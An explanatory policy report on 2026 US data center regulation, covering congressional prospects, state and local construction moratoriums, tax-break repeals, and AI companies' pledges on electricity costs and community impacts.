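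Congress had still not passed a general preemption law by early December 2026, and the bills drafted that year mostly favored state and local authority. None of the three frontier AI proposals would override stronger state laws. Husted's bill left electricity rates to the states, and Sanders's would require a future law to give communities a veto over data centers. Preemption could return in a deal where companies accept federal safety rules in exchange for relief from state ones, but Democrats would have little reason to offer it unless the federal rules were strong.

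### What a Democratic Congress could pass from January 2027

Democrats will be able to choose which bills reach a vote, but most bills will still need Republican support. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can enact it only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

With 51 seats, counting independents who side with them, Senate Democrats would need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto. In the House, a bare majority of 218 Democrats would need 72 Republicans to override a veto. Each additional Democratic seat in a chamber would reduce the number of Republicans needed there by one.

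A national moratorium would not have enough votes to become law. Even with Hawley's vote, 51 Democrats would be eight votes short of ending debate and 15 short of overriding a veto, and some Democrats have not endorsed a moratorium. Trump would almost certainly veto it. In August he wrote that communities rejecting data centers would end up "backwards and poor", according to Newsweek.

A law on power costs has much better prospects. Trump said he would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act, so Democrats could probably enact the voluntary version by dropping their objections. A mandatory version like Heinrich's would be harder to pass. Republicans who campaigned on making data centers pay would find it awkward to oppose, but they could object that it moved authority from state commissions to a federal regulator. The 417–3 House vote was far above the 290 needed to override a veto, but it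 is weak evidence of how Republicans would vote on a mandatory bill that Trump opposed.

The GUARD Act may be the easiest of the AI bills to pass, since every Judiciary Committee Republican who voted supported it. Its problem in 2026 was getting a floor vote, which Democratic leaders could now schedule. Only one Republican has backed the SAFE AI Act, and the frontier proposals would need many more unless Trump decided to support regulation.

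Democrats could use other procedures for narrower measures. A budget reconciliation bill can change taxes and spending, and it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Reconciliation might work for Hawley's September proposal to end special tax breaks for data centers, but not for a construction ban, and Trump could still veto the bill. Democrats could also attach data center rules to a spending bill that the government needs to stay open. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill, and both parties would risk being blamed for a shutdown.

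Congressional investigations don't need 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. Committee chairs could subpoena power contracts and land deals for individual projects, which would give them some of the information that the GRID Act would have required every company to publish.

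## State and local pauses on data center construction

While Congress debated its bills, states and towns began stopping construction. Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums. By summer, local governments had adopted more than 100 pauses, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*.

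### How a moratorium works

Under a moratorium, officials must stop accepting or approving applications for a limited time. Its effect depends on whose approvals it covers. Towns and counties usually control zoning and building permits, state agencies issue permits for air pollution and water use, and a utility or grid operator decides when a site may draw power. A large data center usually needs all of these approvals, so withholding one can be enough to stop it.

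Most local pauses rest on a government's general power to protect public health and safety. It is unclear whether Texas counties can use that power to stop construction. Hill County passed what appeared to be the state's first data center moratorium in May, after hours of negative testimony, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Three months earlier, two state legislators had written that counties had no constitutional authority to impose one and urged the attorney general to investigate any that tried. Hood County's commissioners learned of the letter shortly before they voted down a pause, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers*.

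Robert Paterson, a land-use specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the state had no good test case. He thought Hill County was on good legal ground because its pause had an end date and the county wanted time to study health and safety risks. The county rescinded the pause in June after a developer sued, leaving the legal question open.

Projects already under way are a common source of lawsuits. Under a principle called vested rights, a developer that holds valid permits and has spent heavily in reliance on them can often finish under the old rules. Officials also need to complete a task before the pause ends, usually a study or a new set of rules. If they don't, they have to extend the pause or go back to judging applications under rules they had considered inadequate.

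The main state measures of 2026 differed on nearly all of these points.

| Measure | Smallest site covered | What it holds back | Length | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | 20 megawatts | State and local approvals | Until 1 November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | 50 megawatts | State environmental permits | Until the state finishes a study, within a year according to the governor | In force since 14 July |
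| New York, S10642 | Over 20 megawatts | New permits | One year | Passed in June, not yet signed |
| Texas, grid audit | 75 megawatts | Permission to start drawing power | Until the audit is complete | Reports due 10 December |

### Maine's moratorium and the mill in Jay

In April, Maine's legislature became the first in the country to approve a statewide moratorium. The bill would have stopped towns, state agencies and quasi-independent state bodies from accepting or approving applications for large data centers, according to W.Media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026). It would also have created a council to study the effects of these data centers. The House passed it 79–62 and the Senate 21–13.

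Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium bill, LD 307, because it did not exempt a $550 million data center at a former paper mill in Jay. In her official statement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill with that exemption. The mill closed in 2023, when it made up an estimated 22 percent of the town's tax base. Jay had spent two years on the data center project, which was under contract and had several of its permits. Mills expected it to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.

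Legislators had tried to add an exemption process for the Jay project and another in Sanford, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, called the veto "simply wrong" and said the governor's own AI task force had recommended that Maine plan for data centers. Her position has some force, since a state that exempts every project with local support and a signed contract may have few projects left to pause. But Jay was an unusually good candidate for an exemption, because the project was reusing an industrial site in a town that had lost its main employer.

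On 29 April the House voted 72–65 in favor of overriding the veto, The Maine Monitor reported. With 137 members voting, supporters needed 92 votes and fell 20 short. Data Center Watch wrote that Maine came "within one House vote" of a statewide ban, which makes the result sound much closer than it was. Kail's *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban* also reports a 20–11 Senate vote to sustain the veto, though the House result was enough to uphold it. Mills and most legislators wanted a moratorium and disagreed only over who should be exempt.

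### New York's pause by executive order

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York told reporters in May that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" and didn't want to seem inhospitable to a growing industry. Two months later she announced a moratorium, and she then made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, according to *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026). Hochul said the number and size of the pending projects had helped change her mind. The legislature had also passed a stricter bill in June, so she would have had to take a position anyway.

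The state calls her order the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. It works through one agency, the Department of Environmental Conservation, which must set aside any application to build or expand a large data center if it had not found the application complete by 14 July, according to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*, a section-by-section summary. The pause covers only discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on their own judgment. Towns can keep issuing local permits, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

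The pause ends when another agency, the Department of Public Service, holds a public hearing and then submits a statewide study of data centers' effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. The order also gave the state's development agency 60 days to publish guidance for towns negotiating with developers, covering matters such as local hiring and payments for schools or child care. The Department of Public Service had 90 days to report on how well the companies that own power lines estimate the costs of connecting large customers.

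The order also requires the department to consider, but not to create, a fund that would protect ratepayers if a developer cancels a project. Data centers might have to pay for grid improvements in advance and contribute to an insurance pool. In the earlier example of the $900 million power plant, the pool could cover costs that would otherwise fall on other customers. Cole Jermyn, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, said the order's effect would depend on the department's later work, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

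New York is a small data center market with many applicants. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts to New York's grid, about 18 times the two states' operating capacity. The pause therefore affects how New York's market might grow more than the industry's current plans, most of which are elsewhere.

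Supporters of the legislature's bill think the order leaves out too much. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* says the bill sets a lower threshold of 20 megawatts and requires a local public hearing before any future permit. A 40-megawatt data center could go ahead under Hochul's order but not under the bill. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, spoke at a rally on 2 December as the bill made its way to Hochul.

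A law would also be harder to challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists several unsettled questions about the order, including whether a governor can suspend permits without the legislature and whether developers who have already invested heavily have vested rights. Signing the bill would resolve the question of the governor's authority but not the question of vested rights.

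### The Texas audit was also a pause

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the state's main grid. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that this was "not a moratorium on data center development". But the Office of the Texas Governor said in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) that regulators had to finish the audit before any data center project moved forward, so developers waiting for electricity faced a pause with no fixed end.

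The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), stopped letting data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power. Sites between 25 and 75 megawatts could still connect. The pause immediately held up 17 sites that had finished every other step, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). Their combined peak demand over five years would be 6,608 megawatts.

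Texas needed an audit to find out which proposed projects were real before it could plan power plants and lines for them. Developers had asked for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90 percent of new requests came from data centers. The grid operator, ERCOT, asked developers to prove that they controlled their land and had put up financial security. Some also had to confirm that they had ordered equipment and signed construction contracts, and ERCOT planned to inspect certain sites. Developers that failed or didn't answer would lose their place in the current grid study. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 technical models, and only about 18 percent were acceptable the first time.

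The other half of the audit had much less force. Abbott wanted each project to disclose its tax breaks, water use, owners and noise controls. At a legislative hearing on 19 August, regulators conceded that they had no explicit authority over these community impacts and would rely on voluntary statements, Holland & Knight (2026) reported. ERCOT planned to name the developers that didn't respond, but only in a confidential version of its report.

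Abbott widened the pause on 21 September, six weeks before the election, by telling the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centers until they completed the audits. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, reported that two watchdog groups had found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The next day, Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, reported that the agency said it was complying. By 22 October, the agency had suspended the permits issued since the order and shut down its automatic filing system, according to Sundeen (2026), in *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits*.

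After Abbott lost, the agency resumed reviewing permits. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported this on 18 November, about three weeks before ERCOT's audit reports were due. The environmental pause had lasted roughly two months and produced no new rules. The grid audit may be more useful, since it could remove speculative projects from the state's forecasts even without another pause.

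### City pauses and the projects they can't reach

Many local governments now pause data center construction before anyone has proposed a project. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on 16 June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause two weeks later to write rules on land use and the environment. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no specific proposal. It cited its limited water supply and stopped applications through 2031, long enough to work more like a ban.

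Acting early avoids most disputes over vested rights, because no developer has yet spent money on a local project. But Superior's pause doesn't apply in Hermantown, so if Google builds there, Superior's residents could live near a data center without getting a vote on it or any of its property taxes.

A developer that meets resistance in one place can try another county. CRG, the company behind the Festus project, had earlier proposed a data center in St. Charles, Missouri. It withdrew that application in August 2025 amid public opposition, and shortly afterwards the city passed its yearlong moratorium, which applied only in St. Charles. Festus is in a different county. CRG may have wanted both sites, so the Festus project was not necessarily a replacement.

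Some projects need no vote. If a town's zoning already permits data centers on a piece of land, the owner can build there "by right", and town staff must issue the permit if the plans comply with the written rules. DC Blox took this route in Henrico County, Virginia, where its revised plan used a part of the property that needed no rezoning. A moratorium on rezoning would not have stopped that plan, but one that covered building permits might have if the county had passed it before the company applied.

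In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, declined to rezone farmland for a data center campus intended for Oracle and OpenAI. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use. Michigan law restricts local governments from entirely excluding a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. The township settled within weeks, allowing the project in return for conditions on the site and payments to the community. Construction of the campus, which Fortune valued at $16 billion, began soon after.

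The township might have won in court, but a long case is riskier for a small local government than for a developer with billions of dollars at stake. The settlement also bound the township, so a later moratorium could not simply have undone it. Hill County faced the same imbalance when it dropped its pause. States can make local refusals easier to defend, for example by giving towns clear authority over data centers or paying their legal costs.

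### Ending tax breaks

States can also discourage data centers by denying them tax breaks. On the day she vetoed the moratorium, Mills signed a law that barred data centers from Maine's business tax incentive programs. In Texas, a senior member of the House committee that questioned regulators in August said he planned to sponsor a full repeal of the state's sales tax exemption for data centers and expected it to pass, according to Holland & Knight. Ohio's outgoing governor, Mike DeWine, paused tax breaks while the state reviewed data centers, according to E&E News' *Democratic governors chafe as calls grow louder to reject data centers*.

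Sales tax exemptions for data centers can cost states a lot because the computers inside are expensive. Without an exemption, a company that bought $600 million of computers for a Texas site would owe $37.5 million at the state's 6.25 percent rate. It would owe the tax again each time it replaced them, usually after several years, so an exemption keeps costing the state money for as long as the data center operates.

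Unlike a moratorium, the repeal of a data center tax break doesn't expire or need a study, and it raises money from projects that go ahead. It also stops the state from subsidizing projects that residents oppose. But a developer willing to pay the tax can still build, and the data center will make the same noise and use the same amount of water. Repeal probably matters most for projects that could easily move to a state with lower taxes.

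Several governors have preferred conditions to pauses. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro put conditions on fast-track permits in August (Levy 2026, *Shapiro puts conditions on fast-track perks for data centers amid community backlash*). Maryland's Wes Moore proposed regulations without a pause in September (Willis and Wintrode 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

### What a town can gain or lose from a pause

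The best argument against a local pause is the tax revenue that data centers bring. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of them, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from data centers, much of it from a tax on computer equipment. The money pays for schools and other services that residents would otherwise have to fund themselves or do without. Loudoun has been attracting data centers for decades, so few places can expect as much, but a single project can matter a great deal to a town like Jay.

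The jobs case against pauses is weaker. Mark McManus, who heads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said New York's moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". He is right that construction workers lose work if a paused project never returns, but most of that work ends when the building is finished. On Mills's figures, the Jay project would have created eight construction jobs for every permanent one, with about $5.5 million invested per permanent job. Even 100 permanent jobs would replace only part of what Jay lost when the mill closed, though the town had failed to find a better offer.

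The revenue a town loses from a pause depends on whether the developer waits. Suppose a data center would pay a town $5 million a year in taxes. A one-year pause costs the town $5 million if the developer builds afterwards. If the town uses that year to win an extra $1 million a year for roads or schools, it recovers the loss in five years. If the developer leaves, the town loses $5 million for every year the data center would have run, minus what the town would have spent on services for the site.

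Pauses give the most bargaining power to places that developers can't easily replace, such as those with spare grid capacity or existing power lines. Elsewhere, a neighboring town can offer the developer easier terms. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund argued for statewide standards in New York because separate local rules can shift development from one town to the next. States can lose projects to each other in the same way.

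Supporters of pauses argue that some mistakes are hard to reverse. A town can't move a data center after discovering that it is too loud or uses too much of the local aquifer, and ratepayers may spend decades paying for a power plant. Small towns also rarely have staff who can check a developer's claims about electricity and water. It is not yet known whether pauses lead to better terms. New York's pause is the main test so far, and the state has not finished the study that would end it.

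### The governors elected in November

Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). They take office in January. So does David Crowley in Wisconsin, who wants to pause construction during his state's environmental review.

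The Texas plan could affect the industry most, because about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, promised an "immediate moratorium" on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists her conditions. Companies would have to hire licensed union workers, stop using nondisclosure agreements and prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. The state would end subsidies, and water contracts would become unenforceable if they threatened a community's supply. Texans would get a say in whether and how data centers come to their communities.

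Hinojosa said in July that Abbott could impose a moratorium by emergency order, and she may now have to show that a governor has that power. The commissioners who run the state's utility and environmental agencies serve six-year terms, so she will inherit Abbott's appointees. They followed his orders in August and September, though the environmental agency followed them imperfectly, and they may be less willing to follow hers. Developers also have more reason to sue over a pause that depends on new laws than over one that depends on an audit.

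The Texas legislature holds a regular session of up to 140 days every two years, and the next one runs from January to the end of May 2027. If legislators don't pass Hinojosa's conditions by then, she can call a special session, lift the pause without the protections she promised, or try to keep it in place until 2029.

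## Company promises to pay for power and consult residents

AI companies began promising to protect household electricity bills, one of Hinojosa's conditions in Texas, in January 2026. Microsoft and then OpenAI said that month that they would cover their data centers' electricity costs. Anthropic made a similar promise in February, and seven large technology companies signed a joint pledge at the White House in March. OpenAI published its most detailed promises on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections.

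Most of these promises deal directly with the cost of new power lines. They do less to address how new demand raises the market price of electricity, and ratepayers have few ways to enforce any of them.

### How a data center raises other people's bills

Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* describes two main ways that data centers raise household bills. Connecting a data center to the grid often requires new power lines or substations, and a utility may spread the cost over all its customers. New demand can also raise the market price of electricity when supply doesn't grow as fast.

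To illustrate the first problem with invented numbers, suppose a utility spends $500 million on grid work for a data center and must collect 10 percent of that, or $50 million, each year. Spread over one million households, that adds $50 a year to each household's bills.

A large-load tariff can put that cost back on the data center. It may require a long contract and a minimum charge, which the customer owes even if it uses little power. Without a minimum charge, a data center that used half the power it had asked for might pay only $25 million a year toward the grid works, leaving $25 for each household. An 80 percent minimum charge would raise the data center's payment to $40 million and lower each household's share to $10.

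The bigger risk is that the data center leaves early. If it closes after five years and owes nothing more, the full $50 a year returns to each household's bills. If a 15-year contract instead requires a customer that leaves to pay the remaining minimum charges, the data center would owe ten payments of $40 million, or $400 million, and households would still pay only $10 a year until the contract's original end date. The utility also needs a deposit or bank guarantee, since a bankrupt developer can't pay those charges.

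Even if a data center pays for grid works, it can still raise the market price of electricity. In regional electricity markets, the price for all buyers generally depends on the most expensive power plant needed to meet demand at that moment. Suppose a new data center forces the grid to use costlier plants, and the average price rises from $40 to $45 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year then pays $50 more, the same increase as in the first example, even if the data center has paid for every line and substation. The data center also pays the higher price, but that money goes to power plant owners and doesn't compensate other customers.

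A data center can avoid raising the price of power by adding as much supply as it uses. The supply has to be new, because buying the output of an existing plant leaves less power for everyone else. It also has to be available when the data center needs it. A solar farm may generate as much in a year as a data center uses, but it won't help on a winter night. A data center can also help by using less power during shortages, when prices are usually highest.

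The Trump administration has tried to limit the market effect in the region run by PJM, the country's largest grid operator. In January it reached an agreement with the region's governors, which EPA (2026) described as bringing in more than $15 billion of new power plants. The agreement would also cap what existing plants earn in PJM's capacity market, which pays plants to be available when the grid needs them. By July the White House was complaining that PJM had not implemented the agreement's principles, according to *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026).

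### How much bills have risen

There is no reliable national figure for how much data centers have added to household bills. *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity in areas near data centers cost up to 267 percent more than five years earlier. That is the largest increase found, and wholesale power is only part of a household bill. Fuel prices also changed over those five years, and the comparison starts from 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand.

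The consulting firm ICF forecast that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030, Boak and Daly reported. On a $150 bill, that would add $22.50 to $60. The forecast covers all growth in demand, so data centers would account for only part of the increase.

A data center can also lower other customers' bills if it pays more than it costs to serve, because the extra money helps cover the utility's fixed costs for existing plants and lines. Georgia Power projects savings of about $950 million a year for its customers from 2029, or at least $15 a month for a typical household, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026). The projection depends on expected growth as well as agreements with large customers. If the utility builds for customers who never arrive, households could have to cover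 the costs.

### The promises side by side

| Date in 2026 | Promise | Sites covered | Protection against higher market prices | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Microsoft | Its AI data centers | Rates that cover new power plants | State regulators, if they approve the rates |
| 20 January | OpenAI, Stargate plans | Every Stargate site | Varies by site | None named |
| 11 February | Anthropic | Its data centers | New power, or payment for estimated price increases | Outside experts help with the estimates |
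| 4 March | White House pledge | The signatories' data centers | New power supply | None |
| 7 August | OpenAI, letter to Texas | "OpenAI-developed projects" in Texas | Help with new power generation | None named |
| 17 August | OpenAI, Pike County, Ohio | One leased site | New power plants for later phases | None named; OpenAI reports each year |
| 5 November | OpenAI, National Community Compact | Future US campuses it owns and operates | Lower use when the grid is strained | Independent noise studies; OpenAI reports each year |

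Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set rates that cover the full cost of new generation, transmission and grid upgrades for its AI data centers, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Once regulators approve such a rate, the utility can collect it like any other bill. But Microsoft promised only to ask for these rates, so if regulators set them too low, other customers could pay part of the cost without Microsoft breaking its promise.

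According to Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers' energy prices* (2026), Microsoft's promise set the standard for other technology companies. OpenAI followed about a week later with a promise covering Stargate, its program to build data centers with partners. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) commits the company to paying its own way on energy "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices". Taken literally, this covers market prices as well as grid costs. But OpenAI left the method to be decided region by region, and two of its examples differ considerably.

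In Wisconsin, OpenAI's partners Oracle and Vantage were working with the utility WEC Energy Group on new solar power and batteries, and the developers would pay for all the power infrastructure through a dedicated rate. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy would supply the campus from existing resources, with a new battery that the project paid for. The Michigan plan does less to offset the campus's demand, because a battery can help at peak times but doesn't generate electricity. OpenAI said the plan's design would nevertheless help prevent any effect on other customers' rates.

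Anthropic's promise deals with market prices most directly. The company has promised to pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including any share other customers would normally cover. It will also try to bring new power online to match its use. Where it can't, it will work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" the price increases its data centers cause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026).

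That estimate is difficult to make because analysts have to model what the price would have been without the data center and subtract that from the actual price. In the earlier example, a $5 increase cost one million households $50 million a year. If analysts estimated the increase at only $2, Anthropic would owe $20 million, and households would still be $30 million short. Publishing the method and letting state regulators check it would make the promise much stronger.

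### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on 4 March, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Anthropic was not one of the seven.

The text of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments:

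- build, bring or buy new power supply and pay its full cost;
- pay for all the new power delivery infrastructure the data centers require;
- negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not the data center uses the power;
- hire and train local workers;
- coordinate with grid operators and, where possible, share backup power during shortages.

The pledge's first three commitments would cover most of the problems in the earlier examples if companies carried them out fully. New supply limits the effect on market prices, and paying for unused power works like a minimum charge. But a promise to negotiate doesn't specify how long a company must keep paying or what security it must provide. The pledge also contains no commitment on water or on consulting residents.

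*The Future of Data Center Power*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the pledge is not legally binding. The pledge has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and it gives ratepayers no right to sue. Trump's accompanying *RATEPAYER PROTECTION PLEDGE PROCLAMATION* (White House, 2026) calls the commitments national policy and records that seven companies accepted them, but it doesn't order anyone to pay.

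The proclamation may still matter in rate cases. ArentFox Schiff expects state regulators and groups taking part in the cases to cite the pledge as evidence of what the industry considers a fair division of costs. Another law firm, Perkins Coie (2026), told companies that hadn't signed to expect regulators to measure them against the pledge too. Regulators would still have to write that division of costs into a rate before a utility could collect any money.

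On 23 July Trump extended the pledge to utilities, developers and state officials. Boak and Daly reported that the White House counted 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reported that all 23 governors were Republicans and that Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. The EPA said the pledge now covered 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure reflects how many large utilities signed and does not measure how much of any household's bill the pledge protects.

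Utilities presented the pledge as a commitment to their existing customers. American Electric Power said that "responsible growth starts with protecting current customers", according to the White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026). Many utilities also have a financial reason to welcome data centers, because regulators let them earn a profit on the plants and lines they build. A utility's signature therefore protects customers less than a regulator's order would.

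Trump went further than the pledge and said electricity bills "will actually come down", because companies would send surplus power to the grid. The companies agreed to add extra capacity only "where possible". Boak and Daly wrote that it was unclear whether data centers' own generation would offset rising demand.

### OpenAI's promises in Texas, Ohio and Georgia

OpenAI wrote to Governor Greg Abbott on 7 August, four days after he ordered the audit that delayed data centers in Texas. In the letter, OpenAI (2026) promised that its projects would not shift infrastructure costs onto residential or small-business customers. It promised only to work with others to "support" new power generation. It also offered to minimize water use, limit noise and traffic, and share information on its electricity use and public subsidies.

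The letter applies to "OpenAI-developed projects", and OpenAI told Abbott that his standards largely matched what it already did. The letter named no inspector or penalty. A later audit or law could create those, but the letter alone gave Texas little to enforce.

Ten days later, OpenAI announced more specific plans for a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, where it had agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI (2026) said that SB Energy, the developer, would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and transmission lines needed to serve it. The first 800 megawatts would open in 2028 and rely largely on existing power infrastructure, while later phases would need new power plants. If the first phase draws on existing plants as well as existing lines, it could raise market prices for electricity before the new plants start running.

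OpenAI and SB Energy each committed $40 million to the community. OpenAI also offered Ohio students $84 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool, and put the total benefits at more than $160 million. The credits make up just over half of that total and probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. Cash is more useful to a county that needs child care or road repairs.

OpenAI said it would publish yearly figures on hiring, community spending, water and energy at the Ohio site. It also planned to turn its principles into an "Ohio Community Compact" with specific, public measures. So far, it has given residents only the principles and a promise to negotiate.

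OpenAI's promises in Georgia have more force because one of them is in a utility contract. OpenAI has agreed to let Georgia Power cut deliveries to its planned Effingham County campus by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. It has also promised to pay the campus's full infrastructure and electric-service costs. On 2 November, the day before the election, OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* presented Georgia as a model for its future campuses.

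Reducing a data center's demand during a heat wave can limit price spikes and the need for power plants that run only a few days a year, but it doesn't change the cost of power the rest of the time. The benefit depends on how often the utility can ask for cuts and how long they last. A data center that cuts its use for two hours may not help much in a three-day cold snap.

### The National Community Compact

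On 5 November, OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced a policy blueprint for legislators and a compact listing the company's own commitments. The compact repeats OpenAI's January promise to pay for electricity and grid upgrades. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), it adds financial guarantees that OpenAI will provide before major spending begins, to protect other customers if the company delays, shrinks or cancels a project.

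The guarantees are the most useful addition because they address the early departure that cost households $50 a year in the example. Voters in Perry, Ohio, had just made a similar safeguard mandatory, voting by 87 percent to require hyperscale developers seeking tax breaks to provide financial guarantees and meet noise limits (Gioino, 2026, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*).

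OpenAI told Gioino that the compact had been months in the making and put in writing what it was already promising at its campuses. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, also reported the company's claim that the plans predated the vote. The January, Texas and Ohio promises support this claim, since they contain much of the same material. But OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, presented the announcement as a response to the election. Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, reported that he wrote that voters had made their concerns clear and "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". OpenAI probably wrote most of the compact before the vote and timed its publication with the vote in mind.

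The blueprint proposes that governments require many of the same commitments from every data center developer. State utility commissions would require financial guarantees from large customers, and developers would have to report their water and energy use, noise and hiring. Governments would publish the terms of tax incentives and recover money from developers that broke their commitments. OpenAI argued that voluntary promises need support from federal, state and local rules.

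Some of the proposals would also help OpenAI. It wants faster transmission upgrades, larger tax incentives for clean electricity, and easier grid connections for data centers that can reduce their power use. Easier connections could be a fair exchange if the data centers reliably make those reductions. The tax incentives would move part of the cost of new power from ratepayers to taxpayers, so a company that used them would not be paying the full cost.

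Google made a narrower promise the same day to pay for the electricity and related grid upgrades for a planned $17 billion data center in Wyoming, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*.

### Most of OpenAI's known campuses fall outside the compact

The compact covers future US campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. This limit appears to exclude eight of the nine US campuses that OpenAI named in its January, August and November announcements.

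In January OpenAI named seven:

- Abilene, Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas;
- Doña Ana County in New Mexico;
- Saline Township in Michigan;
- Port Washington and Mount Pleasant in Wisconsin.

OpenAI has partners at all of these campuses. Oracle is involved in five, Microsoft in Mount Pleasant and SB Energy in Milam County. The campuses were also already open, under construction or planned ten months before the compact, so OpenAI may not consider them "future" campuses. Milam County is the least certain case, because OpenAI said it was developing the site with SB Energy.

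SB Energy will build, own and operate the eighth campus, in Pike County, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The site's 8 gigawatts are close to the 10 gigawatts OpenAI originally planned for the whole Stargate program by 2029, so the compact leaves out a very large share of OpenAI's planned computing power.

The program to reduce power use during shortages covers campuses that OpenAI "directly develops", and its first site was Effingham County, according to Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*. Effingham County is therefore the campus most likely to qualify.

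The other eight sites are still covered by some promises. OpenAI's January commitment on energy applied to every Stargate site, and Pike County has its own terms. But residents near these eight sites can't rely on the compact for the guarantees against cancellation or the yearly noise studies. They would have to get those from Oracle, SB Energy or another owner. OpenAI could close much of the gap by refusing to lease a data center unless its owner accepted the same terms.

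### Water, secrecy and residents' say

OpenAI has mainly promised to limit water use through closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water instead of evaporating it. In January it quoted the mayor of Abilene, who said the campus there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. OpenAI expects the Ohio site, once the cooling system is full, to use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. Both amounts would be far less than the four million gallons a day that worried the Snyders in Indiana.

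But closed-loop systems often need more electricity, and some power plants use a lot of water. The compact requires companies to have a water plan for each campus and publish its water and electricity use. Neighbors could check those figures against the local utility's records, so this promise is easier to test than one about market prices.

The compact also limits secrecy, one of the main complaints in Festus. OpenAI won't require public officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a project, but makes exceptions for security, trade secrets and "competitively sensitive information". The last exception could cover a lot, including what a company pays for land or power. Officials could still tell residents that a data center was coming and who planned to build it.

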